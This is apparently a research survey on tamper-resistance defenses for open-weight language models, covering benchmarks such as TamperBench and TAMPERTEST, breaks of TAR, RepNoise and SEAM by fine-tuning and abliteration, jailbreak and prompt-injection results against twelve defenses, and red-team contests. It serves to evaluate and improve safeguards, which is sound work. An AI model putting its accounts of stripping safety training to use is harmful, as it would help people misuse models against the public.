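A language model grades the harm of each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the answer complies with the request and how specific and convincing it is, so incoherent answers score low. The limit on lost ability is still needed, because without it the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro.

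Multiple-choice tests had missed much of the damage to TAR, so MMLU-Pro may not be enough. The team compared it with tests of math, programming, conversation and instruction-following. When MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least a tenth, scores on each of the other tests also fell that much 79% to 89% of the time. But this doesn't rule out a model keeping its MMLU-Pro score while losing its ability to write.

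Every model's worst score was above 0.74. The undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90, and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters reached 0.93 in a smaller trial.

Most of the five released defenses made little difference. CRL, which trains a model to group its representations of harmful prompts together, had a worst score of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. It did somewhat better than the undefended model after harmless fine-tuning, averaging 0.26 instead of 0.35, so it may help a little when fine-tuning weakens safeguards by accident.

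TAR held up best. Its worst harm score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, and after malicious attacks it refused 38% of harmful requests, compared with 10% for the undefended model. However, it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, while the undefended model scored about 45%. Part of that loss came from answers that didn't include an option's letter, but a more forgiving grader raised the score only to 24%. The size of TAR's advantage is uncertain. When the team graded harm with a different model, TAR averaged 0.41 after malicious attacks and the undefended model 0.76, a much wider gap than the one between their worst scores.

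### Checking the copies

*TamperBench* also includes its own implementations of seven defenses. The team applied each to three 8-billion-parameter models (Llama-3, Llama-3-Instruct and Qwen3) and ran the same search against all 21 resulting models.

Copying a defense can introduce errors that invalidate the test. If a bug leaves the defense switched off, the team attacks an ordinary model, and the harm score would not reveal the mistake because a weak defense would be expected to fail in the same way. Even a working copy may differ from the original. Another research group's code contains a version of TAR whose simulated attacker takes one training step, where the original takes 64, so someone who defeated that version would learn little about the published defense.

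The team therefore tested each copy on a task where it should help. Booster, for example, trains a model so that a single step of harmful fine-tuning helps the attacker as little as possible. The team ran the same adapter attack on Llama-2-7B with and without Booster. The copy clearly had an effect, since the undefended model scored 0.18 for harm and the defended one scored 0.03.

The table gives the check for each defense and its average harm score after the benchmark's malicious attacks.

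| Defense | Check on the copy | Average harm after malicious attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | Harm after one attack fell from 0.18 to 0.03 | Within 0.04 of undefended on Llama-3-Instruct and Qwen3 |
| CRL | Success of a prompt attack fell from 15% to 5% | Within 0.04 on the same two models |
| SDD | Partly reproduced its developers' results | Within 0.04 on the same two models |
| RSN-Tune | No benefit found, even with the original code | Within 0.04 on the same two models |
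| CTRL | Harm after one attack fell from 0.58 to 0.37 | At least 0.70 |
| T-Vaccine | 7% harmful answers after an attack, compared with 15% in its own paper | At least 0.70 |
| TAR | Average harm after five attacks fell from 0.760 to 0.717 | 0.79 instead of 0.85 on Llama-3-Instruct, no gain on the others |

The Booster check shows that the copy has some effect, but it is a fairly easy test. The attack brought even the undefended model only to 0.18, whereas the benchmark's full attacks brought models of similar size above 0.8. The check also used Llama-2, while the main experiment used newer models that Booster's default settings may not suit. The TAR check is weaker still, since a drop from 0.760 to 0.717 is hard to tell from noise.

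RSN-Tune's null result is useful because the team also got it with the developers' code, so an error in the team's reimplementation probably doesn't explain it. The test may still have been unable to detect a small benefit.

The team had to change the published settings for two defenses. It trained SDD at 40 times the published learning rate because the original rate had little effect, and gave CTRL a tenth of the training because the full amount made the model forget too much. Even so, CTRL and T-Vaccine left the Llama models with 7% to 9% on MMLU-Pro, about what guessing among ten options would give. The limit on lost ability means little for these models because they had almost no ability left to lose. Ordinary training on CTRL's data caused a similar collapse, so CTRL's method may not be the cause.

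Many of these failures come from attacks outside the defenses' original claims. RSN-Tune was designed to withstand harmless fine-tuning, and CRL was designed to withstand attacks on prompts and their representations.

### Scoring the whole attack

A single score at the end of an attack leaves out how long the safeguard lasted. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TAMPERTEST*, fine-tune a model for 500 steps and test it every 100. They define safety S(t) as the share of WMDP biosecurity questions the model gets wrong after t steps, and capability C(t) as its average accuracy on three general benchmarks. The tamper resistance integral is the area under the product of the two. Their published scores correspond to the average over the T steps of the attack:

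TRI = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ S(t) · C(t) dt.

They use multiplication so that a model can't make up for lost competence with extra safety. To see why the course of the attack matters, they compare a model that fails at step 50 with one that holds until step 400. Suppose, with invented numbers, that capability stays at 0.6 in both models, and that safety drops from 0.75 to 0.40 at the moment of failure. The product falls from 0.45 to 0.24. Over 500 steps,

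- the first model scores (50 × 0.45 + 450 × 0.24) / 500 = 0.26
- the second scores (400 × 0.45 + 100 × 0.24) / 500 = 0.41

A test at step 500 alone would give both models 0.24, although the second forces the attacker to train eight times as long.

The tests, run every 100 steps, are too far apart for many real defenses. A model that fails at step 5 gets the same score as one that fails at step 50, because the next test comes at step 100. When Rosati and colleagues attacked RepNoise and TAR, both failed within 126 steps at most learning rates, so most of the difference between them would fall between the first two or three tests.

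The formula also gives some defenses a lower score when they work as intended. SEAM is meant to ruin a model's abilities when someone attacks it. The resulting fall in C(t) hurts only the attacker, but it still lowers the score, as does a fall before release, which hurts ordinary users.

Dahlgren and Muhamed ranked eleven models. Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model with no special tamper defense, came first with a score of 0.358. The highest-scoring defended Llama model, at 0.321, used latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations during safety training. An undefended Llama model from a slightly later release scored 0.316. The gap of 0.005 is no real advantage, since changing the number of examples per step moved a single model's score by 0.022.

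TAR came last, with 0.145 in the results table and 0.161 in the text. Its high average safety score of 0.917 corresponds to a WMDP accuracy of about 8%. Random guessing would score 25%, so TAR was probably failing to give valid answers. Qi and colleagues had already found that the second TAR checkpoint produced gibberish about basic biology.

### Estimating hidden abilities

Testing a model with prompts gives only a lower bound on what it can do, because someone may later find a better prompt. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) examines whether tampering could provide a more cautious estimate. If changing the weights nearly always recovers at least as much capability as the best prompts, an evaluator can use the tampering result to anticipate what future prompts could elicit.

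They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology knowledge in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of each during training. Adding a checkpoint released by TAR's developers brought the total to 65 models. They ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on each model. The table gives WMDP biology scores, in percent, for the version of each method that best combined forgetting with general ability.

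| Method | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| GradDiff | 25 | 27 | 67 |
| Circuit breaking | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

Testing RepNoise only with prompts would have put its hidden knowledge at 30%, barely above guessing. The fine-tuning attacks took at most 16 steps, and for six of the eight methods a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. So little training could not have taught the models the biology.

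TAR was again the exception, but it again made the model much less capable. Only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised the TAR model's score by more than ten points, but the model scored 1.2 out of 10 on a test of written conversation, compared with 7.8 for the original model. For that reason, Che and colleagues call TAR's robustness unremarkable. This agrees with *TamperBench*, although both teams used weights released by TAR's developers in some of their tests, so the two findings aren't entirely independent.

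On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two harmful fine-tuning attacks matched or beat all five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, then supplied a prompt attack that it kept secret from the authors outside the institute. Fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 models. The estimate is therefore cautious but not a true upper bound. For example, prompts raised the score of the undefended model in the table more than tampering did. All 65 models derive from one original, and versions saved from the same training run resemble each other, so they provide less evidence than 65 independent models would.

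### Learning to pass

Once a test suite is public, developers can adjust a defense until it passes. *TamperBench* reports an experiment close to this. The team searched for the defense settings that best withstood a deliberately weak attack, which was much shorter than the others and had only one harmful example in fifty. On Qwen3-8B, this lowered Booster's harm score under the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength adapter attack, every tuned defense still scored at least 0.82. With only the weak attack in the suite, Booster would have looked like a near-complete success on that model.

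Adding more attacks to a benchmark helps less than one might hope. Che and colleagues found that three underlying factors accounted for 89% of the variation in how well their eleven attacks worked across the models. A defense that stops one attack will often stop similar ones, so surviving all eleven is much weaker evidence than surviving eleven independent attacks.

The search over settings makes *TamperBench* harder to pass than a list of fixed attacks, but it doesn't replace a person who studies the defense to find its weak point. Its nine attacks also don't include abliteration, even though ReFAT, one of the five released defenses, simulates it during training. So a model could pass the whole suite and still fail against a method people already use. Other researchers can add attacks to the code, and organizers could also hold some back, as the UK AI Security Institute did.

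### Harder tests in a newer defense paper

Defenders can also respond to earlier breaks by attacking their own work more seriously. *Fool's Gold* (Russinovich, 2026), posted in August, describes a defense that accepts the loss of refusals. The model behaves normally as released, but after abliteration it tends to give fluent answers that contain a critical error. Russinovich, who works at Microsoft, writes that his methods address two criticisms of earlier work: Qi and colleagues' point that durability tests mislead unless the attacks are developed afresh on the defended model, and Zloczower and colleagues' finding that adaptive fine-tuning defeats tamper-resistance defenses as a class.

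Russinovich's main change is to require that an attack work before he checks how many of the model's answers are wrong. In the original tests of RepNoise and TAR, a failed attack counted in the defense's favor even if the attacker's code or settings were at fault. Russinovich counts an attack as working only if the attacked model refuses at most 20% of a set of harmful requests, writes coherently and actually complies. If an attack fails, he looks for a stronger one. He also set the passing marks before taking the measurements, though he allowed himself dated amendments.

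Seven of eight models passed. In those seven, a judging model found a fatal flaw in 51% to 90% of answers to hazardous requests left out of the defense's training, 27 to 84 percentage points more than without the defense. The eighth, Qwen3.5-9B, reached 20%, half the passing mark, and he reports it as a failure.

He reports several ways around the defense too:

- An attacker who combined 64 answers to the same request recovered a fully usable procedure for 2 of 24 requests on Qwen3-14B, but for 15 of 24 on Qwen3.5-27B, which had passed.
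- Fine-tuning on unverified answers from another model cut the rate of fatal flaws on Qwen3-14B from 83% to 30%.
- Prompts that get past the released model's refusals don't trigger the defense at all.

A human expert confirmed 86% of the judge's fatal verdicts but also found flaws the judge had missed in answers from both defended and undefended models. Correcting for this roughly halved the estimated benefit.

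This is far more informative than one average over 28 attacks, because a reader can see which attack works on which model. The coverage is still uneven, because most of the follow-up attacks ran on Qwen3-14B, where the defense had produced the most flawed answers, and Russinovich did not try the adaptive fine-tuning attacks from Zloczower's group. The defense also requires that no undefended copy of the model be public. Undefended copies of all eight test models are public, so these models only stand in for some future release.

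The paper shows one defender changing his methods, by his own account because of published breaks. One careful paper doesn't establish a trend, especially since Kuo and colleagues had tested their own repair for abliteration mainly against the kind of attack it was trained on.

Outsiders can't yet check the results directly, because Russinovich has released no defended model. Another team would have to rebuild the defense from the paper and show that its copy works. Russinovich has reason to be careful about releasing one, since a wrong procedure can be more dangerous than a right one. In his audit, 6.9% of the defended models' answers appeared to increase the hazard, compared with 1.3% of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models.

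## Public attacks and paid contests in security and machine learning

Researchers have been breaking published tamper-resistance defenses for only about two years. Others have attacked defenses for image classifiers for about a decade, and cryptographers have relied on public attack for much longer. Their experience gives a rough idea of how often published defenses fail and how much confidence long survival justifies. Companies have also offered prizes for breaking their products since at least the 1980s, and security researchers have argued about what an unclaimed prize shows.

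### Image classifiers

An image classifier is a model that gives a picture a label, such as "dog" or "truck". An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered slightly to make the classifier get it wrong. If x is the original picture, y its correct label and f the classifier, the attacker looks for a picture x′ such that

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y.

The bound ε keeps the change hard to notice. A common value is 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1, which lets the attacker shift each color value by up to 8 levels out of 256. The attacker usually finds x′ by following the gradient of the loss, as in fine-tuning, but changes the picture rather than the weights.

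Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined the nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018 that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model but offered no proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defense left the attacker without a useful gradient to follow, so standard attacks failed even though adversarial examples still existed. By estimating the gradient in other ways, Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, all within the threat models stated in the papers.

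One defense altered each picture at random, and its developers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues attacked the defense and reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. TAR may have benefited from a similar effect in the first steps of an attack.

The two defenses that held up both used adversarial training, which teaches a model to correctly classify adversarial examples generated during training. The better one kept 47% accuracy at ε = 0.031 on a standard set of small pictures, compared with about 95% for an undefended model on unaltered pictures. The other defense's developers had claimed only 16% at about half that ε, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15%. Both teams had tested their own models with strong attacks before making their claims.

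*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, though it scales poorly to larger models, lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and does not protect against other kinds of alteration. Adversarial training is a good example of informal certification, though of a modest claim, because skilled attackers had strong reasons to defeat it and couldn't.

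The 2018 study is also useful because it covered nearly all the eligible papers from one conference. Its failure rate of seven out of nine, or 78%, is close to the prior probability of 0.8 used for illustration in the first section. With only nine papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 97%. Studies in which attackers choose their own targets give a less reliable failure rate, even when they break every one.

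### Better tests, and more breaks

In *Obfuscated Gradients*, Athalye and colleagues urged defenders to test their own work with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses tested this way by their developers rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

Tramèr and colleagues then attacked thirteen defenses from leading conferences and reduced the accuracy of every one substantially below the claimed level. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't a failure rate for the whole field, but they reported on every defense they initially selected. The developers of twelve defenses acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the developers of the other did not reply.

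The necessary techniques already existed, but many defenders had reused an attack designed for a different defense without adapting it to their own. In one case, the developers had reimplemented a standard attack and left out a step that normalizes the gradient, which weakened the attack. The code for the original attacks on RepNoise had a similar fault.

Even careful testing could miss a weakness. Tramèr and colleagues initially expected one defense to survive, and they write that its developers "seemed to have done everything right". They then found that the developers had tested it with an attack designed for a slightly wrong goal. Using a better goal, Tramèr and colleagues reduced the accuracy of one version from 30% to 11% and of another from 55% to 37%, though both versions still offered some protection.

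Researchers also tried to standardize the attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run without tuning. It counts a defense as failing on an image if any of the four succeeds. By 2022, the public leaderboard RobustBench listed more than 120 defended models with their AutoAttack scores, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). The leaderboard also gives the best-known accuracy for each model, so readers can account for attacks outside the standard set.

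A standard test prevents some mistakes, but defenders can start to treat passing it as proof that a defense works. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients and cautioned that the list might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had still begun using the five signs as a sufficient test, and that a defense could obfuscate gradients without showing them. Tramèr and colleagues doubt that any fixed procedure can replace an attacker who studies the particular defense.

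Language models may eventually do some of that work. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI agents can write attacks on published image defenses by themselves. Image defenses suit this test because a program can check whether an attack worked by measuring accuracy on the altered images. Attacks on tamper resistance are harder to check because harm and competence are both difficult to measure.

Another difference is the attacker's budget. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to restrict an attacker's computation artificially, so making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't improve a defense. An image defender can accept that rule because ε already limits how much the attacker can change the image. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model faces no comparable limit, so claims about open weights still need to state a budget.

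### Twelve defenses for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, a group that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defenses for language models. The defenses were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to ignore its safety training, and prompt injections, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads. The defenses included special prompts, extra training, separate models that filter text, and checks hidden from the attacker. Most of the original papers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded, but Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses.

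Nasr and colleagues blame the original tests, which used fixed lists of old attacks or generic automated attacks with little computing power. The developers of a defense called MetaSecAlign had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but Nasr and colleagues reached 96%. They reached 100% against circuit breaking, which *Deep Ignorance* had compared with data filtering.

Nasr and colleagues also measured how much knowing the defense helps an attacker. MELON, one of the hidden checks, runs the model a second time and compares its actions. An automated search given no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time on one model. Given full details of the published method, it succeeded 95% of the time. Keeping the method secret would have helped somewhat, but not enough to make MELON a strong defense.

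The results vary more by model than the headline suggests. The table shows the automated search's success rate, in percent, on a set of tasks in which a model uses tools such as email and a calendar.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 75 |
| Spotlighting | 99 | 47 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95 | 69 |
| Protect AI | 90 | 81 |
| PIGuard | 71 | 49 |
| PromptGuard | 94 | 75 |
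| Model Armor | 90 | 56 |
| MELON | 89 | 71 |

GPT-5 Mini without any defense held up better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with any defense except PIGuard. Spotlighting, which marks the trusted parts of a prompt, made almost no difference for Gemini but seems to have helped GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues think a larger search would have defeated GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't run one. For tamper resistance, this is a reason to treat a defense and the model it protects as a single unit, because a result on one model may be weak evidence about another.

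### Five hundred attackers and a prize

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part in 40 challenges, which covered ten models and five defenses. Contestants tried to plant instructions that would make the model take a particular action, and they could see how it responded. A program judged each attempt, and human judges handled appeals. Shorter successful attacks earned more points. Nasr and colleagues report that contestants defeated every challenge.

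The contest and the automated search can be compared on 29 of the tasks. At least one contestant succeeded on each, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favors the contestants, because the group was credited with a task if any one of them succeeded, while the search had only one run. Three people tried all 29 tasks. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

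Only three of the at least 500 contestants attempted the full set. A contest can have many participants but few people examining each target, and the totals don't show how skilled the participants were. Nasr and colleagues suspect that most of the failures came from less experienced people or from people who submitted attempts repeatedly.

Most attempts failed. On one task protected by MELON, 0.4% of submissions succeeded against one version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 11.1% when the defense was off. An average like this can hide a successful attack, as it did for TAR. For a few challenges, the published rate is 0.0%, although according to the text, contestants beat them all. If both are correct, the rates must have been rounded down from less than 0.05%, or fewer than one success per 2,000 submissions.

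The success rates also can't be used to rank the defenses. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of attempts succeeded with PromptGuard on and 9.3% with it off. PromptGuard probably didn't make the model that much weaker. Different people may have tried the two versions, or people may have kept submitting variations of an attack that worked. Contestants also didn't know which defense, if any, they faced. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human attackers full details of the defense, because otherwise the test can miss attacks that depend on those details.

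### Eleven years of attacks on SIKE

Cryptographers organize public attacks through standards competitions. Designers publish complete specifications, and other cryptographers spend several years trying to break them before an agency chooses a standard. In *The Fallacy of Cracking Contests*, Schneier (1998) expected the analysis of the fifteen candidates for AES, an American encryption standard, to take several years. He thought people trusted well-known encryption methods because of long public analysis, not prizes for breaking them.

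SIKE was a candidate in a later competition, run by the American standards agency NIST, for encryption that could withstand quantum computers. It let two parties agree on a secret key over a public channel. Its security depended on how hard it was to find a secret map, called an isogeny, between two elliptic curves. The underlying method, SIDH, dates from 2011.

In June 2021, Craig Costello of Microsoft Research gave a talk at NIST to mark the method's tenth anniversary. The first point in *The Case for SIKE* (Costello, 2021) was "A decade unscathed", though Costello warned that his opinions showed a strong partisan bias. His slides also quote Daniel Apon, a NIST mathematician, who called SIKE a fantastic scheme but cautioned that "the problem is relatively new".

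Cryptographers had found some attacks by then. Slides for a talk by Castryck and Decru (2023) list one that worked for certain unusual settings and another that worked when a party reused a key in SIDH. Neither broke SIKE as proposed. The best general attack took a number of steps proportional to the fourth root of a large prime, p. In the smallest proposed version of SIKE, p is about 2⁴³⁴, so the attack needed around 2¹⁰⁸ steps, far more than any computer could perform.

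On 5 July 2022, SIKE advanced to the competition's fourth round. By the end of the month, Castryck and Decru (2022), in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, had broken one version of it in about an hour on a single processor core. The largest version took less than 21 hours. An account called Doge Protocol (2022) posted the news on the competition's public forum on 30 July.

The attack used a theorem from 1997 and extra information that the two parties publish as part of the method. The theorem predates SIDH, so anyone attacking the method could have used it. *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* describes a similar attack that another team discovered independently, although one member of that team had been working with Castryck and Decru on a related project. Two breaks so close together after eleven years suggest that the right idea had begun to circulate among a few specialists.

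Suppose, for illustration, that there was an even chance in 2011 that SIDH had a fatal flaw, and that any one team had a 1% chance of finding it. After 100 independent teams had failed, the chance of a flaw would still be about 27%. If all the teams had overlooked the same branch of mathematics, their failures would be even weaker evidence of security. The number of years a scheme has survived is therefore a poor measure of its security unless we also know how varied the attacks were.

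The competition still worked as intended, because researchers found the flaw while SIKE was only a candidate. Tamper-resistance research has no such period of organized attack, and RepNoise and TAR had been public for only months when others broke them.

### The case against cracking contests

Microsoft had also offered prizes for solving smaller versions of SIKE, which Costello presented in his 2021 talk. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) puts the larger prize at $50,000. More than a year later, the new attack solved that challenge in less than five minutes. The prize had given cryptographers a clear target, but a year without a winner turned out to be very weak evidence that SIKE was secure.

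In 1998, Schneier objected that most contests had unfair rules because they hid the design from attackers or accepted only one kind of success. In the mid-1980s, FEAL's designers offered a prize to anyone who could decode a particular file encrypted with their method. Nobody won, but cryptographers later broke FEAL repeatedly in other ways.

He also objected that nobody controls the work. If ten people each spend 100 hours on a contest, they may all try the same things, and some may not be competent. He thought the prizes were too small as well. At $125 an hour, $10,000 would pay an expert for two weeks, and the expert might find nothing or lose to someone faster. A reply on the cypherpunks mailing list, *Re: The Fallacy of Cracking Contests* (1998), added that someone who finds a flaw may keep quiet until the product ships, when the flaw is worth more. This is a serious concern for open-weight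 models, because someone who wants to misuse one has good reason to keep quiet about a flaw until the weights are public.

Schneier made an exception for the challenges run by RSA, a security company, which he considered fair because researchers were already interested in the mathematical problems. He and his colleagues also offered $10,000 for the best criticism of Twofish, their own candidate for AES. They published the full design and didn't define in advance what would count as a winning result, so a partial weakness could earn the prize. But he still thought contests were not useful for judging security.

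That conclusion seems too strong for a well-designed contest. How strongly an unclaimed prize suggests that a defense is secure depends on Q, the chance that the contest as a whole would find a break if one exists. Schneier's objections are mostly reasons to expect a low Q. An organizer can raise Q by publishing the whole design, paying well and recruiting people who have broken similar defenses. The organizer can also record attempts to see how much work people did.

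The organizer can also estimate Q by including a target with a known weakness. Nasr and colleagues did something similar by running each challenge with and without the defense. If contestants easily beat the undefended model but not the defended one, they probably didn't fail for lack of skill or effort. But an undefended model is an easy target, so a defense with a subtle flaw known to the organizer would be a better check.

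A contest can also measure how hard a target is to break. McLellan (1997) quotes the rules of a contest whose prizes depended on how quickly the winner finished, with 90 days as the starting point. Finishing in 25% to 50% of that time would win $5,000, finishing in 50% to 75% would win $1,000, and anything slower would win nothing. Prizes for defeating a safeguard in fewer training steps, or for less money, would similarly show how the training or money needed for an attack changes over time.

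Money matters less than Schneier's calculation suggests. The $20,000 in Nasr and colleagues' contest came to at most $40 per participant, enough for about 20 minutes of his expert's time. The participants still defeated every defense. Small prizes can reveal weak defenses when many people enjoy the task. But if a small prize goes unclaimed, it is hard to tell whether the defense is strong or experts spent their time on other work.

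### Recent contests for AI models

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Infosecurity Magazine reported that it opened a contest the same day, with $500,000 in prizes for finding flaws in the smaller model. According to the news site Turkmenportal, teams of up to five people had 21 days to enter, and a panel of experts would award $50,000 to each of ten teams. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety' Practices*, notes that the contest rewarded vulnerabilities that nobody had previously identified.

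*Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), published by MCML, a German research center whose member led one of the teams, reports over 5,900 participants and more than 600 ranked entries. Holistic AI, a company that won one of the ten prizes, also counts more than 600 teams. Teams had at most five people, so 600 teams would have had at most 3,000 members, and a large share of the 5,900 probably signed up without competing. The prize money averaged about $830 per team, which would pay for less than seven hours of work at Schneier's 1998 rate, but a $50,000 prize could still attract people who thought they had a good chance of winning.

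The contest produced useful findings. *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, an account of the closing symposium by the participant ndurner, describes a project that used text in the prompt to get around the model's rules about whose instructions to follow. MCML describes its team's entry as a study of weaknesses in safeguards that depend on the model's reasoning.

But the contest couldn't certify the model, because no result would have counted as passing. The judges chose the best discoveries, much as Schneier's group had planned to do for Twofish. The emphasis on novelty also gave teams little reason to check whether known attacks still worked, although a known attack is just as useful to someone who wants to misuse the model. The weights were also public before the contest began, so any repair would have come too late.

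Another contest, run by the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Gray Swan, tested AI agents and ranked people by how many different breaks they found, then by speed. Gray Swan's published results show five people tied for first place with 924 breaks each, which suggests that they had beaten every available target. If so, the contest was too easy to separate the strongest attackers. The ten leaders each had at least 835 breaks and together won about $54,000. A developer can learn from these results that skilled people can reliably find flaws in such agents, but not how much harder the targets would have to be before those people began to fail.

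The agent challenges in Nasr and colleagues' study and the gpt-oss project that ndurner describes both tested what people can do by changing the text a model reads. Their results provide little evidence of how well a safeguard would resist contestants who could fine-tune the model, prune it or edit its weights.

Attempts would also be harder to count in a contest for tamper resistance. Nasr and colleagues could record every submission because contestants had to use their website. With downloaded weights, a contestant could run hundreds of attacks on their own computer and submit only the best, or give up without telling anyone. The organizer would then know how many people entered and how many succeeded, but not how hard the others had tried. The organizer could supply the computers and record every training run, but some contestants might prefer their own tools.

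## How long breaks took and which defenses went untested

Cryptographers attacked SIDH for eleven years before anyone broke it. RepNoise and TAR have been public for less than two and a half years, and most newer tamper-resistance defenses have had one outside test or none. A defense may be unbroken because it is strong or because nobody has tried to break it, and published papers often don't show which.

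### From publication to first challenge

The table gives the date each defense first appeared and the date another team first reported that it had failed. RepNoise has two rows because its first reported failure was not a break.

| Defense | First published | Outside challenge | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise | May 2024 | August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues | About 3 months | Failure outside the claim |
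| RepNoise | May 2024 | December 2024, Qi and colleagues | About 7 months | Break |
| TAR | 1 August 2024 | 10 December 2024, Qi and colleagues | 131 days | Break |
| SEAM | 2025 | May 2026, Kuo and colleagues | 5 to 16 months | Failure outside the claim |
| Data filtering (*Deep Ignorance*) | August 2025 | October 2026, Rosati and colleagues | About 14 months | Disputed |

Kuo and colleagues would probably object to the SEAM entry. They write that abliteration and prefilling fall within the threat model that recent fine-tuning safeguards are meant to address, because anyone with the weights can use both attacks. But Wang and colleagues claimed only that SEAM resists harmful fine-tuning. The failure is still serious, because a single abliterated version of the SEAM model, which Kuo and colleagues chose using trial questions, answered 58% of the BeaverTails questions harmfully. An attacker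 therefore doesn't need to try all 96 variants on each question.

The filtering result is disputed because the October experiment was short and included no attempt to speed up learning in the unfiltered model. A longer test could show that the defense is broken, or it could restore much of the original claim.

These gaps are the time between publication dates, and researchers usually know about a failure before they publish it. Qi's group had finished evaluating the first TAR checkpoint before the TAR team released the second, which it announced on 14 October 2024. The group therefore had results within 74 days of TAR's publication but did not publish for at least another 57. At the TAR team's request, it spent part of that time repeating its tests on the new checkpoint. During those weeks, someone reading only published papers would have had no reason to doubt TAR's claim. Someone who wanted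 to misuse a model could have found the same weaknesses and never published them.

The table also omits every unbroken defense, which makes breaks look faster and more certain than they are. Suppose ten defenses are published on the same day and attackers break three of them, after 4, 7 and 13 months. The average time to a break is eight months, but if the other seven are still unbroken after two years, the typical defense has lasted at least three times that long. Some of the seven may have lasted only because nobody attacked them, so the times to a break mean little without a count of the attempts.

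### Twenty-four tests of fifteen defenses

The fifteen defenses surveyed by Zloczower and colleagues can be checked against the literature for outside tests. In the count below, an outside test is a published attack on a defense, or on a copy of it, by a team other than its developers. This definition is generous because it includes brief comparisons in papers that promote a rival defense. One such paper, *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), proposes a defense called PATCHER and compares it with three older ones.

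| Study | Defenses tested, out of the fifteen |
|---|---|
| Tamirisa and colleagues, August 2024 | RepNoise, MLAC |
| Qi and colleagues, December 2024 | RepNoise, TAR |
| Che and colleagues, 2025 | RepNoise, TAR |
| Zhang, 2025 | TAR |
| *TamperBench*, February 2026 | Booster, SDD, T-Vaccine, TAR |
| Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, February 2026 | TAR |
| Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026 | TAR |
| Zloczower and colleagues, May 2026 | Booster, CTRAP, SAM-unlearning, SDD, VAA, Vaccine |
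| Kuo and colleagues, May 2026 | SEAM, TAR |
| *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*, June 2026 | Booster, TAR, Vaccine |

Five of the fifteen defenses had two or more outside tests: TAR had eight of the 24 tests in total, RepNoise and Booster had three each, and SDD and Vaccine had two each. Six defenses had one test each: CTRAP, MLAC, SAM-unlearning, SEAM, T-Vaccine and VAA. No test turned up for the other four, Antibody, AntiDote, KT-IPA and LoX.

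These numbers are minimums, because comparisons in the appendices of rival papers are easy to miss. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* may have been a second test of SEAM, since it attacked a small Llama model protected by a self-destructive safeguard. The February 2026 retest of RepNoise doesn't count as independent, because Domenic Rosati led both that study and the original work.

Coverage has also grown in bursts. Before May 2026, only six of the fifteen had an outside test. In two papers posted that month, Zloczower's group tested four more and Kuo's group tested one, bringing the total to eleven. PATCHER appeared a month after the survey, and *TamperBench* reports that dozens of defenses have been proposed in the past several years. The untested share of the whole field may therefore be much larger than four in fifteen.

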